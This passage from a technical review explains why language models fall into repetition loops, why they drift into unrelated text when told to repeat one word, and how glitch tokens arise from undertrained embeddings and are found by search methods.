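The five branches start out equally likely, and changing the temperature keeps them equal. The model therefore leaves the loop by guessing, and it is no more likely to pick the right branch than any single wrong one.

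Guessing can work if the model can recover from a wrong guess. In one variant, the training walks took the right branch half the time and explored wrong branches 20% of the time. A learner that can't tell the branches apart would give each one a probability of 0.14. It would need an average of about seven visits to the root to take the right branch, while a perfect learner would need two. The trained model showed this kind of delay. At temperature 1, its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal in 72% of tests within a length limit that was nearly always enough for the perfect learner.

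Pipis and colleagues saw the same thing in the OpenThinker students, which rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Before the anti-loop training, an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B scored better on tests as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. Afterwards, it scored best with near-greedy decoding. For that model, at least, the benefit of a high temperature seems to have come from avoiding loops rather than exploring more ideas.

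Training against the first token of a loop has a similar limitation, since it makes the backward step less likely without teaching the model to take the forward one. That may be why most of the looping Qwen3.5-4B responses in the previous section still ran to the token limit even after they stopped looping.

### The same mistake at the same fork

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second experiment, each training walk followed a randomly chosen branch out of five to its end and returned to the root if the branch was wrong. A perfect learner gives each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root. The trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The same branch had the highest probability in 80% of pairs of consecutive visits.

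Greedy decoding turns this slight tilt into a loop because it always takes the top-ranked branch. The model visited its most-used branch 11.8 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. This persistence must come partly from the model's learned probabilities, rather than entirely from copying its own earlier choice. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes that branch.

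Raising the temperature above zero is an effective fix here. The model reached the goal about 99% of the time at the positive temperatures tested, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Changing the training walks to favour unvisited branches removed all the loops that occurred under greedy decoding.

On another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a similar error, which implied that the last digit was 0. It flagged the contradiction, started again, and repeated the error several times. Continuing from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the student corrected the error in 19 of 50 attempts and the teacher in all 50. The small random tilt in the artificial task can't explain so large a gap, so this loop probably has both causes.

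### Tasks designed to cause loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks they built to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types are long calculations, such as computing a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi or a circle of people who accuse one another of lying. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

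DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the tasks at temperature 0.6, even with a mild repetition penalty. With their providers' default settings and thinking turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and almost all of these loops were in digits. Statement loops stayed under 3% in instruction-tuned models but reached 45% in reasoning models, which fits the idea that models learn to circle from reasoning text. Numerical loops were common in all types of model, so they need another explanation. Repetition is also correct in some tasks. For example, the decimals of 1/193 recur every 192 digits, so a model that writes them out has to repeat itself, and its only mistake is failing to stop.

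These rates are weak evidence of how often the models loop in ordinary use. Under the same settings, the 7B model looped on 2 of the 30 problems (6.7%) from the 2025 AIME. Some LoopBench tasks are also impossible. One is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from a corner where the coordinates sum to 0 to one where they sum to 36, while avoiding every point in between whose sum is divisible by 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so every path must pass through a point whose sum is 3. Another sample task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and Duan and colleagues count more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop.

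They report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But their results for the distilled Qwen models do show one:

| Distilled model | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| 14 billion | 76% | 56% | 15% |
| 32 billion | 67% | 50% | 14% |

The newer Qwen3 models show no such trend. At temperature 0.6, the rates are 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27% for the 14-billion and 31% for the 32-billion. Size therefore seems to help within some families and not others. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how often failed AIME attempts keep resuming from a path the model has already ruled out, which is closer to semantic looping. A substantial fraction of failed attempts did this, and larger models did it less.

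### What happens inside a circling model

Duan and colleagues then examined the internal states of two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. When exact repetition begins, entropy drops sharply towards zero and the hidden states become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. The researchers compared the hidden states of the same token, such as the "But" that opens a sentence, in successive cycles. The cosine similarity between these states approached 1, which means that the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction.

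That result is less informative than it sounds. A hidden state depends only on the current token and the text before it, so the states should converge when the recent text is the same, regardless of what started the loop. A useful control would be to paste copies of a normal passage into the context, as Xu and colleagues did in their earlier work on self-reinforcement.

Duan and colleagues found that looping responses start to circle in meaning before they repeat the same wording. For each looping response, they averaged the hidden states within every sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The sequence of groups began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, and they use this lead time in an early-warning detector. But several of the recurring groups consist of remarks such as "Wait, let me think differently," so the cycle may partly reflect repeated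 expressions of doubt, which also occur in reasoning that succeeds.

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones. In the looping responses, words that signal a change of direction, such as "But" and "Wait", were unusually frequent just before exact repetition began, and they received an unusually large share of attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that this attention drives the model into the loop. The comparison can't establish that, because a stuck model will write more of these words, and more of them will receive more attention in total.

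One proposed explanation for why the loop continues is a V-shaped attention pattern, where most attention goes to the attention sink at the start and to the latest 128 or so tokens. Once those recent tokens are all repetitions, the model draws mostly on its own loop, and each new copy reinforces it. This is plausible, but attention has the same V shape in healthy text, and induction heads would also attend more to repeated text.

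All of these internal findings are correlations, or co-occurrence on the scale from the first section, because Duan and colleagues did not switch off an attention head or block attention to the recent tokens to see whether the loop stopped. They did find that a new instruction can break many loops. When they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer after a sentence had repeated three times, between 58% and 82% of the looping responses, depending on the model, finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens, though not necessarily with the right answer.

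### Entering a loop and staying in it

Pipis and colleagues mainly explain why a model enters a loop, and Duan and colleagues why it stays there. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, put the two parts into one formula:

$$P(\text{long loop}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the chance that a response enters a loop, $\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more token, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens a loop must last to be counted. The formula leaves out responses that leave the loop and later return to it. If $R$ is 0.3, $\rho$ is 0.99 and $\ell$ is 200, the limit is 4%. Halving $R$ lowers the limit to 2%, but reducing $\rho$ to 0.98 lowers it to 0.5%.

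Whether a model enters a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 continuations of ordinary text by a Llama model, went back to where each loop began, and replaced two tokens with other likely candidates. The looping rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. They didn't test chains of reasoning, where a model that avoids one loop still has to get past the same hard step and may enter another loop.

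Pipis and colleagues used the star graph to study how a model enters a loop separately from how it stays in one. In the variant with exploration, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however long the model had been looping, so greedy decoding can sustain a loop even when this probability doesn't rise. They then made one in every thousand training walks a pure loop. This barely affected the model's first choices, but its probability of jumping back climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. In the variant without exploration, at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. A small amount of repetitive training text can therefore make loops much harder to leave, even if it doesn't start them.

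The context can also cause a model to loop when it would otherwise have avoided it. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student eventually got past its contradiction and then got stuck listing sums of three digits. The teacher had escaped every time it continued from the earlier point. When it continued from this later point with greedy decoding, the context included a long stretch of the student's circling, and the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five attempts.

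Sampling settings can remove a model's remaining chances of leaving a loop. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 excludes all other tokens once each token in the loop reaches a probability of 0.9. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that a probability of about 0.82 is enough if the program first applies a temperature of 0.7. They also pasted up to 200 copies of short passages into the contexts of eleven models. With the 0.9 threshold, escape was impossible throughout the last ten copies for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. With pure sampling, which excludes no tokens, every passage kept at least a small chance of escape.

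A model can also become both more likely to start circling and more likely to continue. Pruning removes parts of a trained model so that it needs less computing power or memory. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), removing 70% of the weights from two distilled Qwen models raised the chance that a step of progress led into circling from at most 3% to about 8%, and made circling more likely to continue. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) has separate results for removing components and for reducing numerical precision. Removing three quarters of a reasoning model's experts raised the share of problems that ended in a loop by 36.7 percentage points, while storing the unpruned model's weights in 2 bits instead of 4 added no loops.

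## Why models fail when asked to repeat one word

Many models told to write one word over and over will comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made this failure known in 2023. Some of the text that ChatGPT produced was memorised training data, so the failure is also a privacy concern.

The unrelated text can be fluent. After 50 copies of the word "as", the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia began to explain how 3D printing works. Studies of loops suggest instead that a long run of one word should be very easy to continue, since Xu and colleagues found that each copy of a sentence makes another copy more probable.

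Yona and colleagues trace the failure to the circuit that creates attention sinks. In their account, this circuit can't distinguish a long run of one word from the first token of a text, so it turns the repeated words into sinks too.

### How LLaMA-2 marks the first token

The paper's main example is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Like most recent models, it represents position by rotating queries and keys. A head's attention can therefore depend on how far apart two tokens are, but nothing in the input marks which token comes first. The network identifies the first token in three steps.

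1. In the first attention layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so heads prefer to attend to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to. Its attention output therefore consists entirely of its own value vector, while every later token receives a mixture. This difference marks the first token so clearly that one neuron in the first MLP separates first tokens from later ones perfectly.
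2. In the second layer, two MLP neurons, numbers 7890 and 10411, respond to the mark. They add very large values to the first token's hidden state, which gives it an unusually large norm (the length of the vector).
3. Heads in later layers attend heavily to that position, which is now a sink.

The third step needs explaining because the model rescales every hidden state before each layer, which removes differences in size. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain it in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They also found neuron 7890, but by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. The neuron writes mainly to a few dimensions of the hidden state. After rescaling, one of these is about 263 times as large as the average dimension, so the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the word is. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and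 many heads have learned queries that match it.

This circuit treats a token as the first if it has no other tokens to attend to. When Li and colleagues blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) did the same to the 16th token in five models and counted the heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average.

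| Model | Heads with a sink at the 16th token, normally | After forcing it to attend only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15% |

Intervening in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, which fits a circuit in the early layers. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key made little difference.

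### How a long run passes for a first token

A word in the middle of a text normally receives a mixture of values from the words before it. If those words are all copies of it, the mixture contains nothing different. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the hidden state at the last copy approaches the state the word would have if it were the entire text.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, followed by copies of "poem", and a head spreads its attention evenly.

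| Copies of "poem" | Share of attention on the ten-token prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The remaining attention goes to the copies. In the first layer, they all have the same value vector because the position encoding changes only queries and keys. After 500 copies, the head's output is 98% the value vector for "poem" and 2% an average of the prompt's value vectors. For a text containing only "poem", the output would be 100% that vector.

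Real heads don't attend evenly, so the proof allows for favouritism. For a prompt of $k$ tokens and $n$ copies, the distance between the two states after one round of attention is at most

$$\frac{2 r k e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ reflects how much the scores can differ between tokens. If $e^{\delta}$ is 20, it takes 20 times as many copies to guarantee the same closeness. The scores have a maximum, so enough copies will always outweigh the prompt, and the proof extends this from one layer to the whole network. The proof doesn't guarantee that this happens within the longest text a model can process, so Yona and colleagues measured the effect in LLaMA-2, using up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla" after a short prefix. The output of the first attention layer did move close to its output for the single word.

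The size of the attention output points the same way. When a head averages different vectors, they partly cancel. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the values as vectors of length 1 that share a common direction, each with cosine similarity $\alpha$ to it. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the head's output is

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

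If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the head attends evenly to 16 different tokens, this gives about 0.30. For the first token, whose only weight is 1, it gives 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 by the 65th. But identical vectors don't cancel, as Li and colleagues point out. An average of 16 copies is as long as the original, so a run of one word keeps the property that sets the first token apart.

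The model treats copies of a repeated word like a first token only after many repetitions because the prompt comes before them. Kiya and colleagues tested 64-token sequences of one repeated token with no opening marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed the very large values typical of a first token. When they put a single different token near the start, the effect subsided in all the copies after it. One different token is enough to prevent the effect over a short stretch, but its influence fades over hundreds of copies.

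### The ablation, the repair and a correct prediction

To find the neurons responsible, Yona and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by how much each added to the hidden state of the opening marker, then set the top candidates to zero. The hidden-state norms fell both at the opening marker and in long runs of repeated words, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce the large norms in both places. The researchers measured only hidden states, however, and not how long the model kept repeating.

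Zeroing the neurons would also remove the sink at the first token, which the model needs. Their patch instead records the activity of neuron 7890 at the second token, where it is normally low, and holds the neuron at that value everywhere after the first token. This preserves the original sink and prevents new ones from forming through that neuron. On five standard tests, the patch changed LLaMA-2's scores by −0.2 to +1.0 points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness and otherwise hardly changed. Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on each of the five.

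Yona and colleagues demonstrate the repair only with example outputs and give no success rate. The repair therefore does not earn the top grade on the scale in the first section, which requires a fix that works on unseen cases.

The theory also predicted that some sequences of different tokens would set off the sink neurons, because it holds that the first layer responds to similarity and not to exact repetition. Yona and colleagues found such sequences in LLaMA-2, containing tokens with norms far above those of ordinary tokens. They did not measure how often these sequences led to unrelated text.

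The step with the least support is the one from extra sinks to unrelated text. Peng and colleagues have some indirect evidence that extra first tokens make predictions worse. They repeated the opening marker eight times and measured how well models predicted the passage that followed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) rose from 3.22 to 3.92, which corresponds to halving a typical probability. Repeating the first ordinary word raised it less, from 3.32 to 3.66. But starting a passage with eight copies of anything makes the text unusual, so sinks may not account for the whole increase.

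The convergence theorem also suggests how a model could produce unrelated text without sinks. If the state at the last "poem" is nearly the same as it would be for a text that begins with "poem", the next-token probabilities will be nearly the same too. The instruction to repeat the word will then have lost its influence, and the model will write whatever might follow "poem" at the start of a text. Testing the patch could distinguish between these explanations, because the patch removes the extra sinks but leaves the prompt's influence just as diluted. If it reliably restored repetition, the sinks would have to be part of the cause, but a few example outputs are not enough to show that it does.

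### Which models show the pattern

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in four models and recorded how many copies it took to create new sinks.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer with the sink neurons | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | third | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | second | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | second | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | second | 7310, 8572 |

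The way the first attention layer detects the first token seems to be specific to LLaMA-2. Even in that model, the effect of repetition depends on the word. "Another", "bit" and "dust" formed no attention sinks, no matter how many times they were repeated.

Other researchers have found parts of this pattern using different measures. Gu, Pang and colleagues (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024) gave models 64 copies of a random token with nothing before them. In the LLaMA and Mistral models, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from over 90% in normal text to zero. The copies all had the same hidden state, so the attention that normally goes to the first token spread over all of them. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise reports that every position behaves like a sink in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM when the input is one repeated token.

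GPT2-XL was an exception, with 62% of heads still using the first token as a sink. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so two copies of a word enter the first layer with different vectors. The convergence proof does not cover such models, and the theory predicts that they should be less prone to this failure.

This explanation fits Mistral and Pythia less well. Peng and colleagues found that removing the opening marker reduced the share of heads with a first-token sink from 87% to 2% in Mistral 7B v0.3, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B. If an ordinary word at the start of a text becomes a sink in few of Mistral's heads, a long run of copies that resembles such a word shouldn't create many sinks either. Yet 1,200 copies did create many sinks in an earlier version of Mistral, and the change of version may explain the difference.

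Kiya and colleagues found almost no first-token sinks in Pythia 1B when they repeated a token, even when they inserted a different one. Yet the 12-billion-parameter Pythia stopped repeating the word after only 50 copies, far fewer than the LLaMA models need to form new sinks. Size may explain this, or Pythia may fail for another reason.

### Losing count of the copies

An older theory concerns whether a model can distinguish long runs of different lengths. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the final hidden states for the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. The paper calls this representational collapse. Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so at some length the two states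 become identical and the model must treat both texts alike.

In Gemma 7B, the states for sequences of ones came close to that limit at a length of about 50. Sequences of varied digits stayed distinguishable for longer, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Gemini 1.5 had related trouble with copying. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first.

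Both theorems rest on dilution, but the 2024 theorem compares a long run with a slightly longer one, while Yona and colleagues compare a long run with a single word. Collapse explains why a model might lose count or miss a different token at the end. It can't explain a sudden change of subject, because nearly identical states lead to nearly identical predictions. If the model wrote "poem" after 500 copies, collapse alone suggests that it will write "poem" after 501.

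A model can miscount repeated words even when its hidden states contain the correct count. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, and the 3B version always answered 14. Probes could read the number of copies from these models' hidden states almost perfectly. In each of the three models that failed, an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network replaced the count with a fixed wrong answer, and ablating that MLP changed the answer.

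Attention was about equally spread over the list whether or not it contained a different word, so Venkatesh ruled out attention sinks as the cause. Ten copies are too few to test what happens after hundreds, so this result doesn't conflict with the account of long runs. But separating the words with commas fixed the count in two of the three failing models even though collapse was not the problem there, so an improvement from commas is weak evidence for collapse.

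### Where in the text the repetition matters

Repeating a word in a model's input can make that word more likely at one later point and less likely at another. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 models up to 30 copies of a noun and measured its probability at two points. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off at around 20 copies in the three models tested at that point. One clause later, in a new sentence, it typically rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, this later probability was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

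Wang emphasises that the average drop from each word's peak was above zero in all 13 models. That was almost certain, because the peak is the highest of six values, including the one at 30 copies, so the drop can never be negative. A more informative result is that the average curve peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Exact repetition also mattered. When words with related meanings filled the same space, the noun's probability was well below its level after 30 copies.

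In the decoder models whose internals Wang examined, attention on each copy fell as copies were added, but total attention on the block grew. This resembles attention sinks, though Wang doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same, and 30 copies are far fewer than the LLaMA models need. The result may help explain why a model that stops repeating the word doesn't return to it. While the model keeps repeating, it is always predicting right after the block, where copies make the word more likely. Once it writes something else, many copies can make the word less likely.

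### Why sinks form at all

The circuit explains how the first token becomes a sink, but not why training produces it. One proposed reason is that softmax forces attention weights to sum to one. Another, proposed by Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues in 2025, is that sinks limit mixing. Su and colleagues list several others, including that a sink adds a nearly constant term to every token's attention output, and that its large values help the model rescale other values.

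Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training small models with an extra learned key in each head, paired with a value vector of zero. About 73% of heads used this key as their sink, the sink at the first token disappeared, and the models predicted text as well as those without the extra key. Spare attention apparently has to go somewhere, and the first token is only a convenient place. In a second test, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between zero and one without making the weights sum to one. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the model predicted text slightly less well.

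*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues instead that sinks result from the very large values that arise at the first token in one early layer, not from softmax. The two views may be compatible. The sigmoid models had no such large values either, so softmax may lead training to create them, and they may then attract attention. Training matters as well as design, since Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from a small model by changing only its training objective.

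### Models with weak sinks or none

If extra sinks cause the failure, models that don't rely on sinks should be better at repeating a word. This could be tested on the gated models of Qiu and colleagues, in which an attention head can switch off its own output. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, these models showed no sink by the researchers' measure.

Later work suggests that gating often weakens sinks without removing them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating cut the attention on the main sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but left the sink's location largely unchanged. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce gating's published effect in the models they trained, which had about a million parameters. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink parameter to absorb spare attention, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token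 can still receive a substantial share.

A direct test would compare a gated model with an ungated one trained on the same text, asking both to repeat the same words thousands of times and recording when each first departs from the task. If extra sinks cause the failure, the gated model should keep repeating the word longer. If the prompt's shrinking share of attention is enough to cause it, both should fail at about the same point, because a gate doesn't restore that share.

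A further comparison could use models with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Their attention output grows with the number of copies of the word, so 500 copies no longer resemble a single one and the convergence proof doesn't apply. If these models failed just as early, neither attention sinks nor the resemblance to a first token could fully explain the failure.

A simpler test needs only LLaMA-2, in which long runs of "the" create extra attention sinks but long runs of "dust" don't. If these sinks cause the failure, the model should be able to repeat "dust" for longer. If it stops repeating both words equally early, the extra sinks can't be the cause.

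## Glitch tokens, which the model barely saw in training

A model that loses track of a word after hundreds of copies can usually still repeat it once, but models fail to repeat a small set of strings even once. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found these strings by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading space is part of the token), though they rarely belonged to the cluster. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, many of them lie close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

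When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat glitch tokens, it returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "reception" for " guiActiveUn". An older GPT-3 model replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words, named other glitch tokens or insulted the user. Its answers varied even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same answer. It answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about as often as with "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several replies were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

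To find more of these tokens, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand failures in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens. They set aside 241 as "merely confused" because ChatGPT had completed fragments, such as turning "ysics" into "physics", which left 133 strange ones. Not all later studies make this distinction, which greatly affects how many glitch tokens they report.

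### How a string enters the vocabulary and then disappears

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Developers can use different text for this step than for training the model.

Suppose a forum user called BrassOtter has posted 80,000 times, and the forum is in the tokenizer's text collection. "Brass" and "Otter" then appear side by side at least 80,000 times. If the last pair added to the vocabulary occurs 50,000 times, "BrassOtter" gets its own token, while a word such as "glockenspiel", with 20,000 occurrences, stays split into several tokens. The developers then leave the threads where this user posted out of the model's training text. In 300 billion tokens of training text,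 "BrassOtter" occurs four times, whereas a token that makes up one in every 100,000 would occur 3 million times.

Something like this probably happened to " SolidGoldMagikarp". Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post traced several of the strings to a Reddit community whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. The readers suggest that the tokenizer's training data included these threads, and that a later filter removed comments without real text. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. ChatGPT's answer of "182" for " TheNitromeFan" hints that some of these comments remained, since a model that had never seen the name would be unlikely to treat it as a number.

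Byte-pair encoding can also leave unused tokens behind even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. It builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, so the first half of a common string must first become a token, even if it never occurs without the second half. Once the longer token exists, the shorter one is hardly ever used. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090.

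### What training does to a token it rarely meets

Each training step changes a token's embedding $E_v$ roughly as follows:

$$E_v \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,E_v - \eta\, g_v$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_v$ is the gradient, which gives the direction to move the embedding to improve the predictions. Weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If the token isn't in the batch of text, it plays no part in the predictions, so $g_v$ is zero. With 3 million tokens per batch, training on the 300 billion tokens above takes 100,000 steps. "BrassOtter" gets a useful update in at most four of those steps, whereas a token with a frequency of one in 100,000 appears about 30 times in every batch.

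In the other steps, the change in the token's embedding depends on the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the embedding shrinks by 0.003% per step, and 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5% of its original length. If the developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting value.

The output side works differently. The matrix that produces the logits has one row $u_v$ for each token, and the gradient on that row at each position is

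$$(p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $h$ is the last hidden state, $p_v$ is the token's probability, and $y_v$ is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For an unused token, $y_v$ is always 0. Every position in the training text therefore pushes the row away from the current hidden state, until the token's probability is close to zero. The input embedding gets almost no training, while the output row gets plenty, all of it against writing the token.

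Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. According to a reader's comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, the embedding's role in prediction then determines where an unused token ends up. This may be why the strange tokens lie near the average embedding in GPT-J, which has separate input and output embeddings, but tend to be as far from it as possible in GPT2-xl.

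A token can therefore fail the repetition test for two reasons. The model may not be able to tell what the string is, or it may recognise the string and still give it a very low logit. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that avoids the second problem, because the model only has to explain the string. The researchers asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about Nitrome, a games studio. With a space before the name, the model received it as "Nit" and "rome" and answered correctly. Without the space, the name became part of the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry. The model evidently had information about Nitrome but couldn't retrieve it from that token.

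Prompts can sometimes make a model write a glitch token. Readers got ChatGPT to write " Skydragon", one of the 133. Another reader searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 write " SolidGoldMagikarp" and raised its probability above 99%, but only by repeating the token throughout the prompt.

### Searching the embeddings

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a systematic search for such poorly trained embeddings. Most models have some tokens that can't have occurred in training. GPT-J, for example, has 143 dummy tokens that only round its vocabulary up to a convenient size. Land and Bartolo use such tokens as a reference and look for others whose rows in the output embedding matrix point in a similar direction. If a model has separate input embeddings, they can also look for input vectors that are unusually short. They then use several prompts to ask the model to repeat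 each candidate.

They found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models. In OLMo, whose training text is public, their indicators tracked how often each token had occurred in that text. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and in Microsoft's Phi-2, but they could not confirm a failure in GPT-2, which has the same token in its vocabulary. This fits the reader's success in getting GPT-2 to write it. The string alone can't cause the failure, because it is the same in all three models, while the models and their training text differ.

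This counts as successful prediction on the scale from the first section, and it makes the first step of the explanation one of the better supported claims about any of these failures. Researchers could get stronger evidence by intervening directly. They could give a normal token an untrained embedding and check whether it starts to cause degenerate outputs, or train only a glitch token's embedding and check whether those outputs stop.

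### Four search methods and what they count

Testing every token is simple but slow, so three other groups developed faster searches in 2024. GlitchHunter, by Li and colleagues, relies on glitch tokens lying close together. It links neighbouring embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests a sample from each, and repeats the process on the suspicious clusters. It needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues report up to 99% precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are glitch tokens) and an average recall of 63%, meaning it missed more than a third of glitch tokens on average.

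*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's internal activity to detect glitch tokens. It labels a small sample of tokens by testing them, records the model's attention weights and MLP activations for each, and trains a classifier on this data to sort the remaining tokens. Over five models, it reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86, and took about 40% less time than earlier methods.

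Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty. They ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy at the point where it should write that token. To avoid doing this for the whole vocabulary, they start from one token $t_0$ with embedding $e_{t_0}$ and estimate the entropy for its 32 nearest neighbours:

$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)\cdot(e_t - e_{t_0})$$

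The gradient $\nabla H$ measures how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly. The program uses it to estimate the entropy at each neighbour, tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, and performance dropped when Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to near neighbours.

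They also compared three of the methods, allowing each 2,000 tokens per model. The table shows how many of those were glitch tokens.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of ten models | 93 | 886 | 980 |

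GlitchMiner's advantage over Land and Bartolo's method is modest on average but large in Llama 2 and Mistral. In Llama 3.1, Land and Bartolo's method found more glitch tokens in the first 1,000 tokens, 664 to GlitchMiner's 568. It also needs the least computation to list candidates, because it only reads the weights, while GlitchMiner must run the model and compute gradients throughout.

GlitchHunter's poor results are hard to reconcile with a precision of up to 99%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a glitch token. Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch if a model fails to repeat it, to spell it with hyphens, or to give its length in letters. Models are bad at counting letters even in ordinary words, so their definition includes tokens with nothing wrong in their embeddings. Wu and colleagues count a token only if the model fails to repeat it in all three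 of their prompts.

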